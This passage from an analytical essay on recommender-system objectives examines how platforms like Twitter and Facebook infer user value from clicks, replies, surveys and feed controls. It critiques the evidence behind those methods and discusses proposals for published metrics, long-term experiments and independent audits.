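The full model can also represent combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum can't. Spending many minutes in the app implied a 91% chance of value after opening a notification from the home screen, but only 64% after a click inside the app, presumably because the user was already there. A platform can refit the model as habits change. For instance, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest when Twitter began to play videos automatically.

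The ordering is less reassuring than Milli and colleagues suggest. They judged the models by whether the results looked sensible, and they added the last links after the second model gave results that didn't. This is a normal way to develop a measurement, but it makes sensible results weak evidence for the final version. Some of the results aren't obviously sensible, either. For example, a reply implies a 93% chance of value, although the later audit of X found that replies hardly reflected users' own values.

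The full model also needs estimates of how often people click on things they do and don't value. Milli and colleagues got these by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The estimated chance that a user values something they clicked on depends mainly on this comparison. If people clicked on random notifications 70% as often as on chosen ones, for example, that chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, regardless of the anchor data. Milli and colleagues call the step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicks without raising value.

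They deliberately report no engagement figures because they were trying to get away from engagement. Instead, they list other checks a platform could make, such as asking users why they press a button, comparing the estimates with survey answers, and watching whether more people complain or leave once the new objective is live. Until someone makes those checks, the Twitter numbers show that the method can run at scale but provide little evidence of whether it measures value.

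### Asking users

A platform can also set the weights from survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that, like YouTube's, predicts survey answers, in this case about short videos. Facebook shows the survey to randomly chosen users in the feed. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) gives the question as "How well does this video match your interests?", with a five-point scale. Meta feeds its existing predictions of other responses into the survey model, so the model learns from the few answers how much each predicted response should count.

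The shop could do the same with a simple regression, but it would need a lot of answers. Suppose it collects 10,000 ratings on a five-point scale, half for each item. About 700 come from visitors who clicked and 40 from visitors who bought. If clicking goes with a rating 0.1 points higher and buying adds another 0.8, the implied weight ratio is 8. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the standard errors are roughly 0.04 and 0.16. The uncertainty about clicks alone means the ratio could be anywhere between 4 and 40, a range that includes the break-even ratio of 15. The live-streaming data from the first section had one answer for every 1,400 viewing records. At that rate, the shop would need 14 million showings to collect the 10,000 ratings.

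Questionnaire answers are an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people who answer surveys differ from people who don't, and an answer depends on the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating them as a direct reflection of true satisfaction. But there is decent evidence that people know their own tastes. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen. After an adjustment for which films they went on to rate, their guesses had a correlation of 0.74 with their later ratings, compared with 0.51 for a standard recommendation model and 0.38 for the site's own predictions. The exact figures are uncertain because the adjustment couldn't fully correct for obscure films that hardly anyone rates afterwards.

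User controls are used less often than clicks but more deliberately. Meta lets people ask for more or less of a kind of post, and reports that some users like a post and then ask to see less like it. In a weighted sum, one of these responses has to outweigh the other. The request to see less seems the better guide to what the feed should show next, since the user was thinking about the feed when making it, while the like may have been a courtesy to a friend. Deliberate responses can also mislead. Moehring and colleagues count long comments as deliberative, but note that some people write them in an impulsive rage.

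Meta reports that its survey model improved engagement and retention as well as satisfaction, so it is unclear what the company would do if users preferred a feed they used less. The choice of survey question also matters. A compulsive gambler could truthfully say that betting videos match their interests very well, but might answer differently if asked whether the videos were worth their time.

Every method in this section requires someone at the platform to choose the outcome, the value of α, the anchor or the survey question. Moehring and colleagues, who define long-term user value by what people want for themselves on reflection, would move part of that choice outside the company. They want platforms to publish their weights and the metrics they use for long-term value, to run experiments of at least 12 months with independent audits, and to let users choose between recommenders, at least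 one of them designed for long-term value. Publishing the metrics would let outsiders argue about them. Letting users choose may change less, because few users ever adjust a control. Moehring and colleagues seem to expect this, since they want the recommender designed for long-term value to be the default for minors in the US and for everyone elsewhere.
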